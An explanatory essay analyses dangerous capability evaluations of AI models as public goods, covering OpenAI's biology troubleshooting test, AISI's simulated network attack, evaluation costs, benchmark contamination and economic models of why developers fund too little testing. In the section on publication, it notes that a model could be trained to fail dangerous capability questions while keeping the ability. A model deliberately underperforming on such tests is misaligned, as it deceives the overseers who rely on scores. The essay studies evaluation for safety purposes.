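# Dangerous Capability Evaluations as Public Goods, and Why Coordination Falls Short

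## What are dangerous capability evaluations, and what is a public good?

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before they release a model, and so do some outside organisations and governments. A developer that finds its model is very good at hacking can train it to decline certain requests or postpone the release.

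Most people whom a dangerous capability evaluation protects do not pay for it or ever hear of it. Evaluations therefore resemble what economists call public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay and which people acting separately tend to buy too little of. How well the label fits depends on what goes into an evaluation and who bears the cost.

### One test from start to finish

TroubleshootingBench is a biology test that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built and still uses. The details here come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model in September.

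Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" capability in biology once it can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known severe threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that such novices get stuck mainly in the laboratory, because they lack both the hands-on knowledge that few people write down and the skill to work out why an experiment failed. Nobody can safely test the harm itself, so the evaluation tests troubleshooting instead.

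To build the test, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write out laboratory procedures they had used. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientist had to change at least several steps so that a model could not rely on recall. The scientists wrote three questions for each procedure. Each question contains a realistic mistake, such as a wrong way of homogenising a sample, along with the failed result, and the model has to find and correct the mistake. After independent experts reviewed the material, the test had 52 procedures and 156 questions. Twelve more PhD scientists took the test to provide a human comparison, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%.

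The next step is to run the model on the questions. Astra answered 48.44% of them correctly. But OpenAI trains its models to decline some risky biology questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model knows the answer. The company therefore computes a second score that deliberately overestimates the model's knowledge by counting every refusal as a correct answer. Astra's second score was 63.46%.

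Someone then has to decide what the score means. OpenAI uses four biology tests to judge whether a model reaches its High threshold, and Astra exceeded the expert mark on three of them. On the fourth, which covers errors in well-known published procedures, it scored 41.36%, below the expert mark of 54%. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, but said that uplift studies (experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without AI help) might later change that view. The safeguards for High models are refusals, automatic blocks and user bans. Four further tests check for "Critical" capability, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen. Astra stayed under the mark on all four, so OpenAI kept the High safeguards and released the model.

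OpenAI believes that TroubleshootingBench is approaching saturation, the point at which models score too well for a test to distinguish between them, and is considering retiring it.

Evaluation results can also lead a developer to pause work well before a release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reports that, after a few days of internal evaluations and separate expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra. OpenAI then tightened its controls on internal use of the model and paused any work that did not comply with them.

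A high score on a capability evaluation is stronger evidence than a low one. If a model completes a task, it can do that task, but if it fails, the evaluators may not have found the right way to bring the ability out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws, a common type of memory bug. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. The result of a test therefore depends on how much effort somebody pays for, and a test done with little effort tends to understate what the model can do.

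### Building a test and running it

An evaluation's tasks, scoring rules, human comparison data and software form its *method*, which the holder can reuse on another model. A *finding* is the result of running the method. Building a method and using it to produce one more finding have very different costs.

The difference is clearest in hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model's score is the number of steps it completes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The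 network has no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended one. AISI kept using the same network for later tests, and recorded 6 complete attacks in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Each of these repeats is cheap. Model usage is billed in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the weights of the last two. Ten runs on either Claude model would cost about $850, excluding the wages of the people who set up the runs and read the logs, which may well be higher.

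Building an evaluation costs far more. A notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's procurement site, records a £590,500 contract for simulated attack scenarios on critical national infrastructure, with work running from January to June 2025. This figure indicates the scale of the cost, but it is not the price of The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. Another notice on the site lists what a supplier had to deliver to AISI for a simulated enterprise network: the environment and its tasks, a working solution to prove that each task is solvable, an automated grader, and human baselines with estimates of the expertise required. The supplier was not allowed to try the tasks on any model that logs its inputs, presumably to prevent contamination, in which a test's content enters a model's training data and makes the test unreliable.

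Human comparison data can be expensive on its own. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, paid people to do its tasks so that it could time them. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the researchers behind that work said this cost over $150,000, not counting the supporting infrastructure, and that the team had made about the minimum number of tasks it needed.

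Reusing an evaluation method spreads the cost of building it over more models. If building the method costs *F* and running it on one model costs *r*, then testing *n* models costs *F* + *nr*, or *F*/*n* + *r* per model. Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is $500,000 and *r* is $1,000. Testing one model costs $501,000, while the cost per model is $51,000 for ten models and $6,000 for a hundred. Anyone who receives the finished method for free pays $1,000 per model.

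Developers do reuse some methods in this way. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, produced a set of virology troubleshooting questions and recruited 36 virology experts for the human comparison. OpenAI ran 322 of the questions on Astra. Another developer used a 279-question version, leaving out the 172 questions that require images (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Neither developer had to find virologists to write the questions.

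Running costs rise, though, as models become able to work for longer. AISI found that about 8% of its hacking tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens per attempt, so a reliable estimate can require several attempts at tens of millions of tokens each. *F* must also be paid again whenever a test becomes too easy for models. Most tasks in METR's original set took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation has to build longer ones as capabilities advance. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark, even at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected that some of the benchmark's historical flaws had appeared in the model's training, so it assembled a new set from flaws that became public between June and August 2026.

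### Who tests and who pays

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the models, along with internal test results and usage data that nobody else sees.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. They include METR, SecureBio and the security company Irregular, which gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor solved 34. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular judged that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, though it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told the American public broadcaster NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

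Government institutes are public bodies that test models. The British one is AISI, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their powers differ from a regulator's, and a later section covers them.

Funders include foundations, government agencies and private investors. Some pay for evaluators' work, while others put money into developers and use test results to decide where it should go. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps what each party can observe and points out that regulators cannot see a developer's capabilities directly, so they have to rely on published scores, incident reports and the news.

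### Public goods and free-riding

Suppose ten households live along an unlit lane. A street lamp would cost £300 and be worth £50 to each household, or £500 in total, so the households should buy it together. But no household will buy it alone, because it would pay £300 for a £50 benefit.

The light from the lamp is *non-rival*, because one person who walks home by it leaves just as much for the next. It is also *non-excludable*, because whoever pays for the lamp cannot keep the light from a neighbour who paid nothing. A public good has both properties. A household that bought the lamp would give each of its nine neighbours £50 of benefit, none of which would appear in its own accounts. Economists call such an effect on outsiders, good or bad, an *externality*. The households could agree to share the cost, but any one of them might *free-ride*, expecting the others to pay anyway so that it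 can keep its money and still enjoy the light.

The economist Paul Samuelson formalised the idea mathematically in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). A community should keep buying a public good until the total benefit of one more unit to all its members equals the cost of that unit. Samuelson also explained that a market will not reach this point because each person gains by pretending to want the good less than they do. Mancur Olson extended the argument to organised groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that even when people share an interest, each will tend to leave the work to the others unless the group is small or something compels or separately rewards its members.

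Suppose a test shows that a model can coach an amateur through failed virology experiments, and the developer adds safeguards as a result. Everyone an outbreak might have reached is a little safer, whether or not they are a customer, and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. The developer paid for the whole test but receives only part of the benefit.

### Everyone wants more testing

None of the parties says there is enough testing. At the end of September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House pledging, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Evaluators want longer and deeper access. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with the model Astra, NPR reported. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least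 20.

Evaluators are short of capacity as well as access. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model some time after its release or skip it altogether. In its work on Astra, AISI did not manage to complete the tests of how well people could monitor the model during long tasks.

More staff and more days would ease each of these shortages, but they would not by themselves make the testing complete. Somebody would still have to list the dangers and the models, check which combinations competent testers had covered, and find a tester for the rest. In Dave and colleagues' map, evaluators design and retire tests, regulators can demand evaluations, and funders move money in response to scores, but no actor is responsible for this coordination.

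## Which parts of an evaluation are public goods, and which are not?

An evaluation includes methods and software, test questions, a result for one model, lessons that hold across models, and the people who do the work. Economists sort goods into four classes by whether they are non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and whether they are non-excludable (nobody can be kept from using them). A public good, such as a stable climate, is both, and a private good, such as an oil reserve, is neither. A *club good*, such as an academic journal, is non-rival, but outsiders can be excluded. A *common good*, such as ocean fish, is open to everyone but can run out. These examples come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners.

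### The parts one at a time

A grading program or scoring rule does not wear out when a second laboratory uses it. Its owner can keep it private, but once it is published anyone can copy it, so published methods are public goods. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how much risky biomedical detail models reveal, publicly releases its list of risk categories, four-level scoring rubric, analysis code and redacted templates, but restricts access to prompts and responses that contain operational detail.

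Secret test questions are a club good, because several developers can use the same questions but the holder decides who gets them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's safety assessment of a coding model it planned to release openly, sorts biology tests by how closely their holders guard them. Some are public, such as WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of questions on hazardous knowledge. Others are private tests of knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, including the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of troubleshooting questions. The last group, also private, covers workflows that lead directly to harmful biological agents. If a developer writes its own questions and shares them with nobody, only that developer can use them. This is common, since most frontier developers run proprietary biosecurity evaluations, according to *BioTIER*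 (2026).

Before release, a finding about one model is excludable because nobody can test the model without the developer's permission. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time. It proposes describing access in three levels, from sending the model prompts with minimal background information up to full access to its internals. Once the developer publishes a finding, customers, governments and rivals can all use it, though they have to trust the developer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model got a particular score without handing over its weights.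 The proof would not show that the testers had tried hard enough to bring out the model's capabilities.

General findings come closest to the textbook public good. Once someone publishes an uplift study, every developer and government can use the results to plan, and one reader's use takes nothing away from another's. AISI's finding that models can complete some hacking tasks only with a larger budget is similar, because every other tester then knows to raise the budget too.

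Trained staff are a private good. A virologist who spends a day writing questions for one laboratory cannot spend that day working for another. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes public exercises to find faults in AI systems by attacking them, observes that the people able to run expert evaluations at scale work mainly for AI companies.

| Part of the evaluation | Does use leave less for others? | Can the holder exclude people? | Class | Main complication |
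|---|---|---|---|---|
| General methods and software | No | Until publication | Public once published, club before | Some methods also help developers improve models, or help attackers |
| Secret test items | Not while they stay secret | Yes | Club | Publication can ruin them |
| Findings about one model | No | Until publication | Club before publication, public after | The developer controls access to the model |
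| General findings | No | Until publication | Public once published | Some are hazardous to share |
| Trained staff | Yes | Yes | Private | Few people have the skills |

### Why publication can destroy a test

Publishing an evaluation's questions can make them worthless, whereas a scoring rule becomes more useful once it is public. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through it and the other by seeing the answers beforehand. An examiner can't tell them apart from the score alone. An examiner testing an AI model also doesn't know what was in its training data. Developers train on huge quantities of text, much of it from the web, so questions posted online can easily be included.

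Some models have memorized test questions and can recite them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes giving four public base models (models that have had only their initial training on text) a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks. Some of the models then wrote out questions from the same benchmark that were not in the input, with answer options and answers.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much training on test questions can raise a model's scores. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on about 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the clean copy averaged 42.5% and the contaminated copy 53.3%. On one mathematics benchmark, the contaminated copy scored 44.5%, compared with 37.5% for a copy trained on 1.2 million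 clean examples. Accidental leaks may well raise scores less, because the researchers leaked the tests on purpose and repeated them.

Contamination can make a model appear to cross a danger threshold even when it doesn't change how models rank. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models' scores on original questions and on paraphrases of them. Leakage mostly raised the models' scores by similar amounts, so the rankings rarely changed. Contamination therefore matters less to someone choosing the best model, but a danger threshold is an absolute score. OpenAI's mark on TroubleshootingBench is 36.4%. If a leak added 10.8 points, as in the experiment above, a model whose true score was 30% would appear to exceed that mark, whatever its rivals scored.

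An inflated score on an ordinary benchmark makes the developer look good, but on a dangerous capability evaluation it makes the model look more dangerous, and the developer may have to add safeguards the model doesn't need. Developers are therefore tempted to lower their scores on these evaluations. A developer that has the questions could train its model to do badly on them while leaving most of the underlying ability in place. Researchers use WMDP to test methods for removing hazardous knowledge from models, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that a lower WMDP score does not demonstrate that the capability is gone. Counting refusals as correct answers, as OpenAI does, guards against a model that declines to answer, but not against one trained to get those particular questions wrong.

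Keeping a test set private closes only one route to inflated scores, as *Benchmark Contamination* points out. An AI agent with web access may find relevant answers during the test itself, and even an uncontaminated score is hard to interpret if nobody reports which tools the model had and how many attempts it got. Private questions may also measure slightly different skills from the public version. In Dave and colleagues' simulated AI market, switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three. They offer this as a hypothesis, and user satisfaction is very different from danger, so it is weak evidence about hacking or virology tests.

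Published questions are therefore closer to a common resource, like fish in the open sea, than to a public good, like street lighting. Anyone can use them, but each developer that lets them into its training data permanently makes the test less useful for everyone else.

### A model of a test that wears out

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this loss of value mathematically. They write a model's score as

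*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is systematic bias (contamination, for example), *ε* is random error and *B* is the test's *validity*. When *B* falls, the random error grows. If *σ* is the typical size of *ε*, the variance of the score around the true quality is Var(*ξ*) + *σ*²/*B*².

Validity is the sum of what each question contributes. A question with difficulty *θ* contributes

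*ω* × *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where *ω* is its weight and *c* is the capability of the best current models. The function *φ* is largest when the question's difficulty matches that capability. A question that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, does not help to distinguish between them. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 for an unseen question to 1 for one that has leaked completely or that developers have fully tuned for.

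Suppose a test has three equally weighted questions at difficulty levels 1, 2 and 3. Let *φ* be 1 when a question matches the models' level, 0.5 when it is one level away and 0 beyond that. For models at level 2, validity is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2. Once models reach level 4, only the hardest question contributes and validity is 0.5. If that question has half leaked, validity drops to 0.25. With *σ* at 5 points, the typical random error rises from 2.5 points to 10 and then to 20, even though the test is the same and its scores may look better than ever.

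Restoring validity requires harder questions, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises faster and faster with difficulty because fewer people can do it. In their model, a planner acting for society would stop investing at Samuelson's point, where the last dollar spent creates one dollar of social value. A private producer receives only a fraction *α* of that value, so it stops earlier. If *α* is 0.25, the producer stops when its last dollar still creates four dollars of social value, because it keeps only one of them.

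This result depends heavily on *α*, which Esposito and Zhang have not measured and list as an open question. They also treat a benchmark as non-excludable, which is reasonable for a public standard. A holder of secret questions can charge for access and may keep more of the value, although it probably could not charge everyone whom a safer model protects. Their measure of precision also misses contamination that raises every model's score by the same amount, because *ξ* is then a constant and adds nothing to the variance. The score can then look precise but fall on the wrong side of a danger threshold.

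Esposito and Zhang argue that good question writers are scarce, using pay data from micro1, a commercial platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average they earned roughly 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. These premiums are consistent with scarcity, but micro1's business depends on demand for expert labour, and the data cover pay on only one platform. They also don't cover virology or hacking, so they are weak evidence about the cost of a dangerous capability evaluation.

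One practical idea does carry over from Esposito and Zhang's model, which is to separate openness about questions from openness about procedures. Publishing live questions makes them less useful sooner, while publishing how evaluators choose questions, check for leaks and retire old tests lets outsiders judge the evaluation without spoiling it. The BioDisclose release policy makes a similar division, although its stated reason for withholding prompts is safety.

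### Results and methods that are hazardous to share

The information that makes an uplift study useful can also make it dangerous. If a freely available study reports that a particular model gets novices past a step that usually stops them, developers learn what to block, but attackers also learn which model to use and what to ask it.

The researchers who built *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on biology tasks, weighed this and decided to publish. Major AI companies already use it before releasing models. In the impact statement, the researchers acknowledge an "attention hazard", meaning that publication could draw notice to capabilities that people might misuse. They omitted the prompt for the Screening Evasion task and argued that the other tasks test abilities already described in public literature. They may well be right, but they were judging a risk they had helped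 to create, and the page does not mention any outside review of the decision.

Methods can be hazardous as well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, calls some work on assessing dangerous capabilities an "area of mutual interest", but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system could be sensitive to share. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability through better instructions, tools and repeated attempts. For example, evaluators need tools like Naptime, the software that made GPT-4 Turbo so much better at exploiting memory bugs, but an attacker could use it to find flaws, and a developer could build it into a product.

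Blomquist and colleagues call the general problem the "safety-capability paradox", in which some safety measures are hard to advance without also advancing what AI systems can do. They try to sort safety work by how easily it separates from capabilities work, and they list testing protocols for safety properties as separable but evaluation frameworks that require sophisticated AI reasoning as entangled. It is unclear how much an evaluator's elicitation methods would add to a developer's own efforts, since developers already have strong reasons to get the most out of their models. The concern is stronger for a less advanced developer, which could learn more from a leading evaluator's techniques.

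Sharing with a vetted group can keep much of the benefit while limiting the hazard, but what is shared then becomes a club good, and somebody has to decide who may join.

### Best effort, summed effort and weakest effort

Public goods also differ in how individual contributions combine, which affects who has a reason to contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished cases where the amount available to everyone is the sum of all contributions, the smallest one (*weakest link*) or the largest one (*best shot*). The economist Scott Barrett gives an example of each in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, wherever they happen. A disease is eradicated only when the last country eliminates it. One successful polio vaccine served the whole world.

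If five developers test their models with thoroughness 9, 9, 8, 8 and 2 on a scale of ten, the sum is 36, the best effort is 9 and the weakest is 2. Which number matters depends on what the testing is for.

The quality of evaluation methods seems to depend on the best effort, and coverage on the weakest. One excellent virology test can serve every developer, but an attacker can pick the model that nobody tested properly. The research group AI Impacts (2016) put the technical problems of AI safety in the best-effort class, alongside asteroid defence. It thought governments would probably make a substantial attempt at these problems if they led AI development and were not racing one another.

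Economists seem to disagree about how well best-effort (or "best-shot") goods are supplied. Hirshleifer found that they suffer the worst undersupply, because everyone can wait for somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in laboratory experiments that free-riding was greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link ones. Barrett, though, expects the good to be supplied if one party's own benefit exceeds the whole cost. If a method costs $500,000, a developer that gains $600,000 from it will probably build it, and the rest of the field gets it free if the developer publishes. If three developers would each gain $200,000, the method is still worth building, but none of them will build it alone. Barrett's examples of projects that needed such pooling are the CERN particle physics laboratory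 and the ITER fusion reactor.

Methods fit the best-effort description only roughly. Several good tests are better than one because they check different obstacles and help reveal errors in one another. Tests also become less useful over time, so the field keeps needing new ones. Methods seem closer to the "better shot" goods that Cornes (2007) studies in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, where the largest contribution counts most but the others still count. General findings look more like a sum of contributions, since each extra participant in an uplift study makes the estimate a little more reliable, whoever pays for that participant.

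The weakest-link description of coverage needs two corrections. First, an untested model matters only if it is capable enough to be dangerous, so coverage depends on the least-tested of the strongest models. Second, outsiders can sometimes test a model that its developer has not. When a developer publishes its model's weights, AISI can test the model without asking, as it has done with several. But it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and it still needs the developer to grant access to a closed model.

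Hirshleifer's finding that undersupply is milder for weakest-link goods is encouraging for coverage, but it depends on each party seeing that its own lapse would undo everyone else's work, and caring enough to prevent it. The economist Hal Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that identical participants, each choosing individually, can produce the socially best level of effort. When participants differ, the one with the lowest benefit relative to cost sets the level for everybody, and adding participants tends to make matters worse because that lowest ratio tends to fall. AI developers differ a great deal in money, expertise and exposure to public criticism, so Varian's second case seems to fit them better.

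Smallpox eradication shows that a weakest-link effort can be fragile even when it is a very good bargain. Barrett reports that eradication cost about $100 million more than continued control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. It still came close to failing, partly because countries' voluntary contributions were so small.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

The Oxford Martin paper considers whether AI safety as a whole is a public good. Its case for calling safety a global public good starts from free-riding among companies and countries. The label gives governments a reason to spend money and coordinate, and points them to arrangements that have worked in public health and environmental protection. Blomquist and colleagues add that a powerful state might pay for some safety work out of self-interest and benefit everyone else.

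There are also objections to calling AI safety a public good. A handful of companies and countries build the most advanced AI, and describing safety as everyone's responsibility could make them seem less responsible for it. Companies may invest less in research if they expect to share the results. Poorer countries may suspect that universal safety rules would hold back their development. Many had the same concern in climate negotiations, where governments eventually accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities". And a company could describe work that mainly improves its products as a contribution to safety, a practice critics call safety-washing.

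Blomquist and colleagues answer this partly by separating the goal from the tools. A low risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, while the staff, computing power and some of the knowledge that produce it can be private or restricted. This supports the classification in the table above but leaves open who should pay, and the objection about responsibility is strongest on that question. Releasing an untested model puts outsiders at risk, and the usual economic remedy for such an externality is to make whoever creates the risk bear the cost. A developer that tests its own model is paying for a hazard its product may create. The argument for sharing the cost is much stronger when a developer publishes a good virology scoring rubric, because its rivals would otherwise have had to build one themselves.

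## Why would each developer pay for less testing than all of them want?

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) presents economists' standard model of who pays for a public good, and how much, when nobody coordinates. Each person gives the amount of money that suits them best, taking the others' gifts as fixed. The outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Under weak assumptions there is exactly one.

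### Five developers

Suppose five developers, A to E, each decide how much to spend on dangerous capability evaluations, and everyone benefits from what any of them buys. Total spending is *X*, in millions of dollars. Developer *i* pays its own share *x*ᵢ, and its net benefit is

*v*ᵢ × ln(*X*) − *x*ᵢ

The weight *v*ᵢ measures how much developer *i* has at stake. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra test is worth less than the one before. For illustration, let *v* be 10 for A, 4 for B and C, and 1 for D and E. A could be the market leader, which would lose the most revenue if a disaster led governments to shut the industry down.

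When total spending is *X*, one more dollar of testing brings developer *i* a benefit of *v*ᵢ/*X* dollars, so it is worth paying only while *X* is below *v*ᵢ. A therefore wants a total of $10 million, B and C want $4 million, and D and E want $1 million. Once A has paid $10 million, another dollar would bring B or C only 40 cents and D or E only 10 cents, so those four pay nothing. A has no reason to spend more, and *X* stays at $10 million.

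If the five developers decided together, they would count the extra dollar's benefit to all of them. That benefit is 20/*X*, because their weights add up to 20, so they would keep paying until *X* reached 20, or $20 million. The rest of the public also benefits. If its weight is 80, the total weight is 100 and the best amount for everyone is $100 million, which is ten times what A buys and five times what the developers would buy under a perfect agreement.

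Such an agreement is also harder to reach than it looks. Under the obvious plan, each developer would pay in proportion to its stake, so A would pay $10 million, B and C $4 million each, and D and E $1 million each.

| Developer | *v* | Pays when each decides alone | Net benefit | Net benefit if all pay in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| B and C, each | 4 | 0 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
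| D and E, each | 1 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| All five together | 20 | 10 | 36.1 | 39.9 |

The group gains $3.9 million, but four of its five members lose because they already get $10 million of testing for free, and doubling it is worth less to them than their share of the cost. B and C would pay at most $2.8 million each, and D and E at most $0.7 million each. A would have to pay the rest, at least $13.1 million of the $20 million, which is more than the $10 million it pays without an agreement. A would still gain overall, but it might find the deal hard to explain to its shareholders.

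Small voluntary contributions do not help either. If B gave $1 million, A would cut its own spending to $9 million, because A wants a total of $10 million whoever pays for it. This effect is usually called *crowding out*. In a stronger version, a government taxes the givers to supply the good itself, and their gifts fall by the full amount of the tax. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (2007), an editorial marking the 1986 paper's anniversary, lists this among the results that startled economists. The same effect could make a grant for testing less effective.

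More equal developers would buy less testing. If all five had a weight of 4, the group would still want $20 million of testing, but each developer would be content with a total of $4 million, so they would buy only that much. A closer race between companies of similar size could therefore reduce testing even if nobody cared any less about safety.

A can also gain if it makes a believable commitment to spend nothing, perhaps by closing its evaluation team. B or C would then want to pay for $4 million of testing. A's benefit from that is 10 × ln(4), or $13.9 million, compared with the $13.0 million it keeps when it pays for everything. Total testing falls from $10 million to $4 million. An announcement alone would not work, because B would know that A would still want to raise the total to $10 million after B had paid.

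### When small members exploit large ones

Mancur Olson, whose work on collective action introduced the general problem, described this result in small groups as a tendency for the small to exploit the great. He meant only that the largest member pays a share of the cost well above its share of the benefit. In the example, A gets half of the developers' benefit and pays the entire cost.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the idea to NATO, where an army that deters an attack protects every member. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Some Americans put their country's larger share down to moral superiority, but Olson and Zeckhauser thought it better to ask first whether national interest could explain it. The alliance had also consistently failed to raise the number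 of divisions that its own members had declared necessary. AI developers are in a similar position when they sign statements calling for more testing than they pay for.

Larger NATO members tended to spend a larger share on defence, but the pattern is loose. Ranking the 14 members by the size of their economies and by the share they spent on defence gives a correlation of about 0.5, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal fits the pattern worst. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, the second-highest share, because it was also holding on to its colonies and so had a private reason to maintain an army whatever its allies did. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.7.

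Free-riding can also weaken in an emergency. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Britain maintained its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it more and more free help. A country that feels in mortal danger may spend everything it can on defence, and an AI developer might react the same way for a while after a serious accident.

The developer of the Beam model used SecureBio's virology questions, which is weak evidence for Olson's claim that small members of a group rely on large ones. SecureBio is a nonprofit, and OpenAI, a much larger company than Beam's developer, used the questions too.

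### What the model leaves out

In the simplified version, A's spending depends on its stake, not its wealth. In the full model, richer contributors give more. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review a case in which one person pays for a public good and two others pay nothing. If each of the two gives the payer a dollar, all three may end up better off, because the payer will spend some of the extra money on the good. But the two would have to agree to do this together, which is the same coordination problem again.

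A bigger weakness is the assumption that contributors care only about the total. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that if this were true, the fraction of people who give to charity would shrink towards zero as the population grew. Real charity is very different, so he concluded that a realistic model has to include other motives for giving. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) similarly calls the assumption's implications untenable. AI developers certainly have other motives, and the total that the model predicts depends on how strong those motives are and which kinds of test they lead developers to pay for.

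The strongest reason for a developer to pay for testing itself is probably that it needs to decide what to do with its own model. OpenAI could not have learned from a rival's tests whether Astra belonged in its High category for biology. A developer therefore has good reason to test its own model even when its rivals test theirs thoroughly. This means *X* in the model fits spending on reusable methods and general findings much better than it fits the cost of running a test on one more model. Free-riding should be worst where a developer would have to write the questions and recruit the experts for a test that everybody else could then use.

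Customers also give developers a reason to test, but only for some risks. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht distinguishes safety-focused evaluations from commercial assurance services, which check a smaller range of capabilities and risks and which ordinary market demand can sustain. A bank that buys a chatbot will want to know whether it leaks account details, but has little reason to pay for a test of how well the model coaches an amateur virologist, since the bank's customers are no more exposed to an outbreak than anyone else.

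A frightening test result can also help a developer's reputation, because it advertises how capable the model is. Leicht argues that developers exploit this when they choose what to feature in their safety reports and whom to give access. He thinks it favours dramatic demonstrations of what a model can do over careful measurements of how often it does it, because a 1% rate makes almost as good a headline as a 50% rate. Companies may also compete on how safe they appear. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, warn that this can encourage companies to test for risks that shrink as models improve, rather than the dangerous ones, which grow.

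Sacks (2021) modelled public goods such as open-source software, whose contributors also gain private benefits like status. In his model, motives like these reduce free-riding but can lead to too much of the good as contributors compete for attention. Capability evaluation could end up with many eye-catching demonstrations and very few of the slow studies that measure whether a model really helps people.

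Developers fear a disaster that would discredit the whole industry, but that fear doesn't solve the problem, because every developer shares the benefit of avoiding one. The weights in the example already include this motive. Legal liability would add to a developer's weight. If courts held A liable for $30 million of the public's $80 million stake, A's weight would rise from 10 to 40 and it would spend $40 million.

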